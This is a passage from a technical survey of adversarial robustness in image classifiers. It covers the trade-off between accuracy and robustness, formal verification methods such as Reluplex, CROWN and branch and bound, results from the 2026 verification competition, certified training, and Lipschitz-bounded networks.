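Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, tested which images trigger the collapse. They sorted each batch by the network's confidence in the correct class and doubled the budget for one group at a time. Training collapsed when they did this for the low-confidence images, most of which the network already got wrong, but not for the high-confidence ones. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 also shows the progress in single-step training. Under AutoAttack, the 2020 random-start method scores 42.80% and the single-step method GAT 47.68%, while two ten-step methods score 47.74% and 49.46%.

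### The accuracy cost, measured across the field

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy without giving an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on four RobustBench leaderboards. Its references include the best ordinary model on the same dataset and an ordinary model with the same architecture. The same-architecture comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training. Exact architecture matches exist for only 90 of the models, and the last column covers only these.

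| Leaderboard | Robust models | Mean clean accuracy | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |

The average gap of 7.9 points for CIFAR-10 equals the drop from 95.2% to 87.3% that Mądry and colleagues reported in 2017, partly because the average includes both old and new models. The mean clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those published in 2024. Even so, the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ budget are on average 5.9 points less accurate than the best ordinary model. For the ten most robust ImageNet models, the average gap is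 13.1 points.

The accuracy gaps between robust and ordinary models of the same architecture are rough, because Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published papers and code collections that used different training recipes. On CIFAR-100, only ten models have an exact match. The true gaps may well be larger than those in the last column, because about a quarter of the robust CIFAR models had additional training data and the ImageNet references come from an older recipe that newer ones have surpassed.

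### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a simple problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Each input has one strong feature, which equals the label (+1 or −1) 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. It also has many weak features, each equal to a tiny multiple of the label plus a lot of random noise.

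Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a signal of 0.03 times the label and noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each one is nearly useless alone, but the noise in their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the average has the correct sign 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 turns each signal of 0.03 into −0.03, which makes the averaging classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every classifier for this problem faces a tradeoff between clean and robust accuracy. If the strong feature matches the label with probability p and a classifier has clean accuracy 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most δp/(1 − p). With p = 0.95, a classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

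In an even starker example, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into segments of length ε that alternate between two classes. The perfect classifier has a natural error of 0%, but an attacker can always push a point into the next segment, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer is more robust, with natural and robust errors of 50%.

Both examples depend on classes that lie too close together for the budget, which does not seem to be true of photographs. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images with different labels. Even the closest pair differed by about 0.21 in the ℓ∞ norm, more than three times the combined size of two 8/255 budgets (0.063). There is therefore a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on these images. People also recognise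 the attacked pictures easily. Tsipras and colleagues proved that the trade-off can be unavoidable, but the loss of accuracy on real images may come from the training method or the amount of data instead.

Some later results support this reading. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combined TRADES with self-training, in which an ordinary network labels extra images, to reduce the loss of accuracy. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) identified the training images that an attacker can flip with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Attacking these images less strongly during training hardly affected the network's robustness, and a well-chosen attack strength improved its clean accuracy. This suggests that at least part of the usual loss of accuracy is not needed for robustness.

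### Robustness needs more data

Two years earlier, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had offered an explanation that fits robust overfitting well, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their model, the inputs of each class scatter around a centre, θ* for one class and −θ* for the other, with random noise of the same size in each of d dimensions. They proved that one training example can be enough for high clean accuracy, but that high robust accuracy can require a number of examples that grows roughly with √d, whatever the learning method.

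To see where the difference comes from, suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, every entry of θ* is 1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The simplest classifier uses one training example, multiplied by its label, as its weights. Each weight is mostly noise, but the small signals add up across the dimensions. The score of a new input averages 10,000 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so errors are very rare.

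An attacker who may change each entry by 0.5 can shift the score by 0.5 times the sum of the sizes of the weights, as in the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues. Because of the noise, the weights have an average size of about 4.1, so the attack shifts the score by about 20,000 and almost always flips the answer. Most of that shift comes from the noise in the weights, which is harmless on clean inputs. Averaging 25 examples cuts the noise in each weight from 5 to 1 and the average size of a weight to about 1.2. The attack then shifts the score by only about 5,800, which the classifier withstands.

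How much extra data robustness needs depends on the problem. Schmidt and colleagues also studied a model in which each input value is +1 or −1, which is closer to MNIST's black and white images. A classifier for this model that first rounds each input value to +1 or −1 can be robust after a single example, which may be why MNIST is so much easier than CIFAR-10. The main reply to their result was that the additional examples do not need labels. Wang and colleagues prove a version of this for the same Gaussian model, where the number of unlabelled examples needed to close the gap is proportional to √d. The improvement Rice and colleagues got from unlabelled images is consistent with this.

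### Predictive but fragile features

Neither account explains what an ordinary network has learned that makes it so easy to fool. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that images contain patterns that really help to predict the label but can be reversed by a small change, like the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps, including those that people do not notice.

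Their main experiment trained a network on images whose labels all look wrong:

1. Take a CIFAR-10 training image, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the image slightly (by at most 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm) so that an ordinary network labels it "cat".
3. Put the altered image, which still looks like a dog, into a new training set with the label "cat".
4. Train a new network on this set alone and test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

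The new network classified 63.3% of the real test images correctly. In a stricter version, the new label was always the next class in the list, so that everything visible in a picture pointed to one particular wrong answer. The new network still scored 43.7%, against 10% for guessing. The small changes must therefore have carried real information about the classes rather than being meaningless quirks of the first network. This would also explain transfer, because networks trained on the same data pick up the same fragile patterns.

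In a second, converse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt every training image to keep only the features that an adversarially trained network relied on. A new network, trained on these images in the ordinary way, had a clean accuracy of about 85% and an accuracy of about 48% under attacks of size 0.25 in the ℓ2 norm. A network trained the same way on the original images has almost no accuracy under such attacks. Vulnerability thus depends on the data as well as the training method. The result also suggests that robust models are less accurate because adversarial training removes patterns that ordinary models use to gain their last few percentage points of accuracy.

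Preetum Nakkiran replied in *Adversarial Examples Are Just Bugs, Too* (2019) that some adversarial examples contain no such information. When Nakkiran repeated the relabelling experiment with changes constructed to fool one network but not transfer to others, the new network did not learn to classify real images. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that such examples exist, since they had claimed only that fragile features are one source of adversarial examples. Removing those features from the data would therefore not be enough to make a network robust.

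## Verification and training for provable robustness, 2017–2026

Adversarially trained networks score well under attack, but proofs of their robustness are very hard to obtain. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) used PGD to train a CIFAR-10 network that kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation budget of 2/255. A leading verification tool, given 1,000 seconds per image, could not prove the network robust on any of the first ten images. Since 2017, researchers have worked on this problem by building faster verification methods and by training networks that are easier to verify.

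### A network as a set of constraints

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, turned verification into a problem for a constraint solver. Each hidden unit gets two variables, b for the total that enters the unit and f for the value that leaves it. The network's weights give linear equations that link each b to the f values of the previous layer, and every unit adds the constraint

f = max(0, b).

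The budget adds linear inequalities that keep each input value within ε of the original. The last constraint requires a failure: some other class must score at least as high as the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, it has found an adversarial example, and if it shows that no such values exist, the network is robust at that input.

Without the ReLU constraints, this would be a linear program, which the standard simplex method solves quickly. Each ReLU has two linear cases, active (b ≥ 0 and f = b) and inactive (b ≤ 0 and f = 0). A solver could try every combination of cases, but a network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

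Reluplex can often avoid splitting a ReLU into its two cases. The simplex method lets variables temporarily exceed their limits and repairs them one by one. Reluplex also lets a unit's input b and output f temporarily violate f = ReLU(b). Suppose a network computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be at least 0.5. The algorithm starts with every variable at 0 and raises the output to 0.5. Because the output is the sum of the two f values, it also raises the first f to 0.5. The first unit's b is still 0, so the algorithm repairs the mismatch by raising b and x to 0.5. The second unit's b becomes −0.5 and its f stays at 0, which satisfies the second ReLU. Every constraint now holds at x = 0.5, and the algorithm has not had to split either unit.

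In the experiments, Reluplex split a unit only after repairing it five times. Each split narrows the range of other variables, which can show that other units are always active or always inactive. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the rest.

Reluplex was tested on 45 prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs, whereas earlier dedicated tools had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. With a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered all eight simple test questions, the commercial optimiser Gurobi answered three, and the best general-purpose logic solvers answered two each. Harder properties took much longer. Reluplex needed about 110 hours in total to prove, for 41 of the networks, that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold when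 the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It timed out on the other four. In another test, it found an input on which a network contradicted the lookup table it was meant to replace.

Verification time also grew quickly with the perturbation budget. For one input, Reluplex proved robustness in 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and in about four hours at ε = 0.1. It used ordinary floating-point arithmetic for speed, so rounding errors could in principle make a proof wrong.

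### Why exact verification is hard

Katz and colleagues also argued that the problem is NP-complete, meaning that it is NP-hard although anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. The argument turns a classic hard problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "p or q or not s". Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU can then test the condition:

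1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − s))).

The result is 0 if p and q are 0 and s is 1, and 1 otherwise. The results for n conditions add up to n only if all the conditions hold. A method that could always tell quickly whether the output can reach n would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly.

A network's inputs are continuous, so the NP-completeness proof also has to force each one to 0 or 1. The expression that Katz and colleagues give for this also allows every value in between. The property can exclude those values by requiring x − ReLU(2x − 1) to be zero, since for x between 0 and 1 this holds only at 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021) repaired the flaws in the original proof. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, so verification methods can still be fast on many of the networks people train.

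### Mixed-integer programming

Gurobi had failed on the aircraft networks whenever it needed to split cases. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, made this kind of solver far more useful by giving it better information. They first computed a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the total entering each unit. If l is positive, the unit is always active for the permitted inputs, and if u is negative, it is always inactive. Either way the unit is linear and needs no choice. For each remaining, unstable unit, a variable a that can only be 0 or 1 selects the case:

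f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u·a, f ≤ b − l·(1 − a).

These inequalities force f = b when a = 1 and f = 0 when a = 0. The solver then searches for the lowest margin the constraints allow, and the image is robust if that margin is positive.

The difficulty now depends mainly on the number of unstable units, which is why tight limits matter. Tjeng and colleagues verified networks with more than 100,000 ReLUs. For one MNIST network at ε = 0.1, they found adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and proved the network robust on the rest, so the upper and lower bounds on its robustness were equal.

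### Bounds from intervals

Incomplete methods gain speed by checking a larger, simpler set of outputs than the network can really produce.

The method that requires the least computation is interval bound propagation (IBP), which computes a lower and an upper bound for every unit, layer by layer. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and biases b lie in a box with centre c and half-widths r, the outputs lie in a box with centre Wc + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces any negative bound with zero.

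Take a network with two inputs, x₁ in [0.4, 0.6] and x₂ in [0.1, 0.3], and the output

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂).

The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.5, 0.9] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0.1, 0.5]. Both intervals are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds the output between 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. But the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, whose true range is [0.2, 0.6]. The computed interval is twice as wide as the true range.

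Every interval is exact until the final subtraction, which makes the bound loose. An output of 0 would require the sum to be 0.5, which happens only when x₁ is 0.4, and the difference to be 0.5, which happens only when x₁ is 0.6. The intervals give the range of each quantity but don't show that both depend on the same x₁. In a deep network, this kind of error can build up from layer to layer.

### Bounds from straight lines

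A method that keeps each unit's dependence on the inputs avoids this error. In the example, it would cancel x₁ and find 2x₂ exactly. It becomes inexact only when a ReLU is unstable. If x₂ instead lies in [0.3, 0.5], then x₁ − x₂ lies in [−0.1, 0.3], so the second ReLU may be active or inactive. The true output range is [0.6, 1.0], and intervals give [0.4, 1.1].

The graph of a ReLU bends at zero. The smallest convex shape that contains it between l and u is a triangle:

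f ≥ 0, f ≥ b, f ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l).

The mixed-integer program reduces to these constraints if a may take any value between 0 and 1. Replacing every unstable ReLU with its triangle turns verification into a linear program. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, avoided solving that program for every image by using its dual, a related problem in which any permitted solution gives a valid bound. They computed a good solution with one backward pass through the network. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, used a semidefinite relaxation, a different kind of convex problem, for networks with one hidden layer.

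In the example, the sloping upper side of the triangle is f ≤ 0.75(b + 0.1). Putting x₁ − x₂ in place of b gives

output ≥ 0.25x₁ + 1.75x₂ − 0.075.

The right-hand side is lowest at x₁ = 0.4 and x₂ = 0.3, where it equals 0.55. This is much closer to the true minimum of 0.6 than the bound of 0.4 from intervals.

CROWN, published by Huan Zhang and colleagues in 2018, bounds each unit with one line above and one line below. It works backwards from the output, replacing the units of each layer with their lines until the bound depends only on the inputs. Activation functions other than ReLU can be bounded in the same way. For an unstable ReLU, any lower line f ≥ αb with α between 0 and 1 is valid, but the choice of α affects the final bound. In the example, the upper limit on the output is 1.1 − 0.1α, so α = 0 gives 1.1 and α = 1 gives the exact value of 1.0. A later version, α-CROWN, adjusts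 these slopes by gradient ascent for each problem. *Position* (2025) notes that intervals are more general, while convex relaxations usually give tighter bounds.

### Branch and bound

Suppose the proof has to show that the output never falls to 0.58. The triangle's limit of 0.55 is too low. Branch and bound splits the problem at the unstable ReLU and bounds each case separately:

- If x₁ − x₂ is at least 0, the output is 2x₂, which is at least 0.6.
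- If x₁ − x₂ is at most 0, the output is x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.7 over the whole box.

Both limits exceed 0.58, so the proof is complete. A larger network may need many splits, and a poor choice of units to split on can greatly increase that number.

The limit of 0.7 ignores the condition that defines the second case, x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, but β-CROWN uses this condition. Adding β(x₁ − x₂) with β ≥ 0 cannot raise the expression in this case, so the minimum of x₁ + x₂ + β(x₁ − x₂) over the box is still a valid lower limit. That minimum is 0.7 + 0.1β for β up to 1, so β = 1 gives 0.8, the exact answer for this case.

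α,β-CROWN combines both ideas and runs on graphics processors. It also adds cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points from the relaxation. For smaller networks, it can pass tight bounds to a mixed-integer solver.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers have compared their verifiers at an annual competition since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on thirteen tools, which the organisers ran on rented computers of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer. The main track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, and the best tool on each set received 100 points. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic one. The last column includes answers that lacked a valid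 counterexample.

| Tool | Score out of 2,400 | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the problems. Vibecheck came close, although its two developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. SuperSimple runs PGD and then CROWN and α-CROWN, without any splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. Part of that gap comes from problem sets it did not handle, but it fits the general pattern that finding a counterexample is often easy and proving that none exists usually takes a search.

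The 94% applies to a selected set of problems and does not mean that tools can now verify most networks. The organisers of some sets made the problems harder by leaving out images that plain CROWN could prove, while time limits and the choice of networks keep other problems solvable. The aircraft networks from 2017 are still included, now with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The largest network, an ImageNet classifier with 138 million parameters, appears in only 18 problems, and some of these let the attacker change only one pixel. The two vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, have fewer than 80,000 parameters each, and the budget for them is just 1/255.

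The incorrect answers show that a proof is only as reliable as the program that produced it. One set therefore includes counterexamples that PGD rarely finds, to catch tools that wrongly report a proof. Another encodes 100 logical formulas with known answers, much as the NP-completeness argument does. Near the decision boundary, rounding can still make two programs disagree about the same network and input. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to supply proofs that others can check.

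### Training on an upper bound

Better tools help little if the network itself is too hard to verify. Certified training addresses this by changing what training minimises. Where adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst loss, certified training minimises an upper bound. It uses a verification method to compute the lowest possible lead of the correct class over every other class, and puts these leads into the loss:

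worst loss within the budget ≤ L_ver = loss(lowest possible leads).

If L_ver is small enough, the network is provably robust at that training image.

Wong and Kolter trained networks on their linear relaxation and proved that no attack at ε = 0.1 could push the error of an MNIST classifier above 5.8%. Raghunathan and colleagues proved a limit of 35% at the same ε. Both methods required a lot of computation and were hard to apply to larger networks.

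In 2018, Gowal and colleagues trained with intervals instead. The bounds of an untrained network are so wide that training on them directly tends to fail, so they raised the budget slowly from zero and moved the weight from the ordinary loss to the verified one:

κ·loss(x) + (1 − κ)·L_ver, with κ falling from 1 to 0.

These loose bounds can still be useful because training can change the network until they become tight. In the first interval example, ReLU(2x₂) has the same output as the original network for every permitted input, and intervals bound it exactly, at [0.2, 0.6]. Training on interval bounds pushes a network toward computations like this one, which intervals bound tightly. The network may lose useful computations that intervals handle badly, which lowers clean accuracy.

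CROWN-IBP, from Huan Zhang and colleagues, computes interval bounds for the hidden layers and uses CROWN's backward pass only for the output. Its original training schedule shifted towards pure interval bounds as training went on. In 2021 Shi and colleagues made interval training faster and more accurate with a special initialisation, extra penalty terms and normalisation layers.

Later methods stopped insisting on a true upper bound during training. SABR, by Müller and colleagues, uses PGD to find a damaging point within the budget and passes a much smaller box around that point through the network. In the example above, the interval for the output extends 0.2 too far on each side, and with a box a tenth as wide it would extend only 0.02 too far. The small box does not cover the full budget, so the resulting loss guarantees nothing. The guarantee comes afterwards, when a complete verifier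 such as α,β-CROWN checks the finished network over the whole budget. MTL-IBP, by De Palma and colleagues, mixes the two losses directly:

α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv,

where L_adv is the loss at the PGD example. The weight α, unrelated to CROWN's slopes, moves training between the two extremes. Melis and colleagues varied the corresponding weight in their own method on TinyImageNet, a set of 64 by 64 pixel photographs in 200 classes. As they lowered it, clean accuracy rose, and certified accuracy rose with it for a while before dropping sharply.

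### What the methods achieve on CIFAR-10

For years researchers tuned their own methods and compared them with published figures for the others. With CTBench, a library and benchmark, Mao, Balauca and Vechev put the methods into one code base and tuned each by grid search. Certified accuracy mostly went up, especially for the older methods. But the search favoured certified accuracy, and this sometimes lowered clean accuracy markedly.

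Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, therefore searched for the whole range of trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. They ran 300 training trials for each method and budget, using an optimiser that maximised both at once. The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The "published" figures for IBP come from Shi and colleagues' improved recipe, and the last column gives results for the settings that Kaulen and colleagues chose for comparison with CTBench.

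| Budget | Method | Published | CTBench | Retuned, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 69.18% / 55.99% |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 67.60% / 57.11% | 76.33% / 60.94% |
| 2/255 | SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 77.86% / 63.61% | 80.15% / 64.44% |
| 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 78.82% / 64.41% | 79.87% / 64.54% |
| 8/255 | IBP | 48.94% / 34.97% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 50.98% / 35.35% |
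| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 46.29% / 33.38% | 48.25% / 32.59% | 52.47% / 34.41% |
| 8/255 | SABR | 52.38% / 35.13% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 56.06% / 34.26% |
| 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 53.35% / 35.44% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 54.18% / 35.27% |

The newer methods beat plain interval bound propagation by about eight percentage points of certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 2/255, but the two are almost equal at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger budgets has stalled, and the certified accuracy results support this.

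All of these figures are probably too high, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common in this area, to keep their results comparable. When they tuned on a fifth of the training set instead, the trade-offs on the test images were worse in nearly every case. Differences of less than half a point also mean little, since changing only the random seed can shift a result that much.

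Two recent methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network of the same design. De Palma's CC-DIST trains the new network to reproduce the teacher's internal features. AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, uses only the teacher's class probabilities:

(1 − α)·D(teacher(x), student(x′)) + α·L_ver,

where x′ is a PGD example against the student and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The student thus learns to answer on the attacked image as the teacher answers on the clean one. Ordinary adversarial training rewards an ever larger lead for the correct class, whereas the teacher's probabilities set a finite target. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother.

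| Network | Clean / certified at 2/255 | Clean / certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| CC-DIST | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| MTL-IBP, VNN-COMP 2026 | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |

The last row comes from networks that Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP and submitted to the 2026 competition as a source of hard problems. At 2/255 this older method beats both distillation methods on both measures, so careful tuning has so far helped at least as much as distilling from a teacher. In a comparison that used AD-CERT's settings for both methods, AD-CERT certified 65.20% at 2/255 and CC-DIST 59.80%, but CC-DIST's published result is almost five points higher than its result there.

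Certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 has barely changed since 2021, when Shi and colleagues reached 34.97%. Clean accuracy has risen from 48.94% to 57.19% at about the same certified accuracy. In Melis and colleagues' comparison, SortNet, a network with a bounded Lipschitz constant, has the highest certified accuracy at that budget, 40.39%. Brau and colleagues explain that such networks provide a certificate from a single forward pass.

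The accuracy lost in gaining provable robustness is clearest when students are compared with their teachers. At 8/255, AD-CERT's teacher has 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but almost no provable robustness. The student has 53.69% clean accuracy, 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 35.84% provable accuracy. Its true robustness is therefore known to within a point, but its accuracy is about 20 points lower than the teacher's on clean inputs and about five points lower under attack.

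Verification time now limits certified accuracy too. With 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left 6.58% of the test images undecided for the competition network at 2/255, so its true robust accuracy could be anywhere from 66.04% to 72.62%. A wider version of the same network had better clean accuracy (85.37%) but a certified accuracy of only 60.28%, with 14.33% undecided, so it may still be the more robust of the two. Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying their MTL-IBP networks for this budget. A limit of 100 seconds per image cut this to 208 hours and left the comparison between settings unchanged, so they recommend that researchers compete on verification that takes little compute instead of on ever longer searches.

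Larger images remain difficult to certify. On TinyImageNet, at a budget of only 1/255, Kaulen and colleagues' best MTL-IBP network certified 30.67% of the images, with 39.75% clean accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) attributes the popularity of probabilistic certificates to this poor scaling.

### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

Training with plain interval bounds has often produced better networks than training with much tighter linear relaxations. This is surprising because certified training minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a tighter bound should give a better network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021), Jovanović and colleagues explained that a tight relaxation can make the loss discontinuous and harder to optimise, because gradient descent relies on small changes in the weights having small, predictable effects.

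CROWN's usual rule for the line below a ReLU can make the bound jump after a tiny change in the weights. The rule sets the slope to 1 if u is larger than −l and to 0 otherwise. Suppose l is −0.2 and u is 0.199. The slope is 0, and the lower limit on the unit's output is 0, which is exact. If the weights change slightly and u rises to 0.201, the slope becomes 1 and the limit drops to −0.2. The interval limit stays at 0 throughout. The jump does no harm during verification, because the CROWN and interval limits are both valid and the tool can keep the better one.

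A second reason is the effect of training on the network. Melis and colleagues cite work by Mao and colleagues, which found that interval training makes a network's interval bounds much tighter and that methods without intervals do not. A loose bound that training can tighten may be more useful than a tight one that training cannot optimise.

Later results support the explanation based on the loss. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca and colleagues, 2024) averaged the loss over small random changes to the network's weights, which removes jumps. Tight relaxations then outperformed looser ones in many settings, though training with them took a lot of compute. The retuned results above also show exceptions to the paradox. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP has about five points more certified accuracy and seven points more clean accuracy than plain intervals.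 It does best there when training keeps much of the weight on the CROWN bounds to the end, whereas at 8/255 it does best when training shifts almost entirely to intervals.

### Limits of convex relaxations

Even with perfect optimisation, a relaxation that treats each ReLU separately has limited tightness. In the second example, the triangle is already the smallest convex shape around the unstable ReLU, so no method of this kind can raise the limit above 0.55 without splitting, although the true minimum is 0.6. For *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 years of processor time to solve the best relaxation of this kind exactly on networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solutions closed little of the gap between what faster relaxed methods could prove and what PGD could break. Leading verifiers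 therefore split cases and add cutting planes, which can link several units.

Training a different network for the same task does not remove the limit completely. Baader and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, proved that even the tightest single-unit relaxation cannot exactly analyse any ReLU network that computes the larger of two inputs, whatever its weights or number of layers. This theorem applies only to exact bounds. Baader, Mirman and Vechev had shown in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) that for every continuous function there is a ReLU network that approximates it as closely as desired and whose interval bounds are also as close to exact as desired. Such a network may be enormous, and the 2019 theorem provides no method for training one.

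## Networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant, 2013–2026

Interval and linear bounds follow the range of every unit through a network. A cheaper kind of proof needs only one number for the whole network. This is the Lipschitz constant L, the most by which the network can multiply the distance between two inputs:

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖x′ − x‖₂, where F(x) is the list of class scores.

If L is small and the margin is large, no small change to the image can alter the label.

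The Lipschitz constant of a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix is the matrix's largest singular value, or spectral norm. A matrix that triples horizontal distances and halves vertical ones has singular values 3 and 0.5, so its constant is 3. A ReLU has a constant of 1. When one layer feeds into another, the constant of the pair is at most the product of the two constants.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each of AlexNet's eight layers of weights. The bounds ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product, which bounds the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, is about 790,000. They pointed out that a small bound guarantees that there are no adversarial examples, but a large one does not imply that any exist. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review,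 still gives the product of spectral norms as the basic bound for such networks.

### From margin to radius

Suppose an attacker changes an image by ε in the ℓ2 norm. The list of scores then moves by at most Lε. To flip the label, the attacker has to lower the correct class's score and raise a rival's. The most damaging way to use a movement of length Lε is to split it equally, which shifts each score by Lε/√2. The margin therefore falls by at most √2·Lε, and the label cannot change within the radius

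R = m(x) / (√2·L).

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved this result and built a training method on it.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives a picture a score of 0.9 for cat and 0.5 for dog. The margin is 0.4, so the certified radius is 0.4/√2, or about 0.283. This is just above 72/255, one of the three radii that papers usually report for CIFAR-10, along with 36/255 and 108/255. An attack at that distance could at worst bring both scores to 0.7. The calculation needs only the scores, so it takes no more computation than an ordinary prediction.

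Now suppose the network has ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 2. The product rule guarantees only that L is at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The same margin gives a radius of about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one grey level in a single pixel value. Larger scores would not help, because multiplying them all by 100 also multiplies L by 100.

A network's true Lipschitz constant can be far below the product of its layers' constants. If one layer doubles horizontal distances and halves vertical ones, and the next does the reverse, the product is 4, but the two layers together leave every distance unchanged. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated this gap on a small network that Wong and Kolter had used for MNIST. After ordinary training, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find, and the median certified radius was 0.012. After training with their method, the ratio was 1.42 and the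 median radius 1.02. That radius was slightly larger than the median change DeepFool had needed to fool the ordinary network, which was 0.97.

These radii are in the ℓ2 norm. On CIFAR-10, a radius of 0.283 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to 1.3 grey levels.

### Penalties on the weights

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, were the first to turn the suggestion of Szegedy and colleagues into a training method for robustness. They penalised every weight matrix W by

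(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖², where I is the identity matrix.

For a square matrix, the penalty is zero only if W is orthogonal, which means that it can rotate or reflect its input but not stretch or shrink it. All of its singular values are then 1. After each ordinary weight update, the method takes one small step that lowers the penalty:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

This step changes each singular value s to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.5, four steps in a row take a singular value from 0.5 to 0.999. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR-10, so one step takes it from 0.5 to only 0.5001, and the next ordinary update may undo that change. The weights came close to orthogonal over a whole training run, but this does not give an exact value of L.

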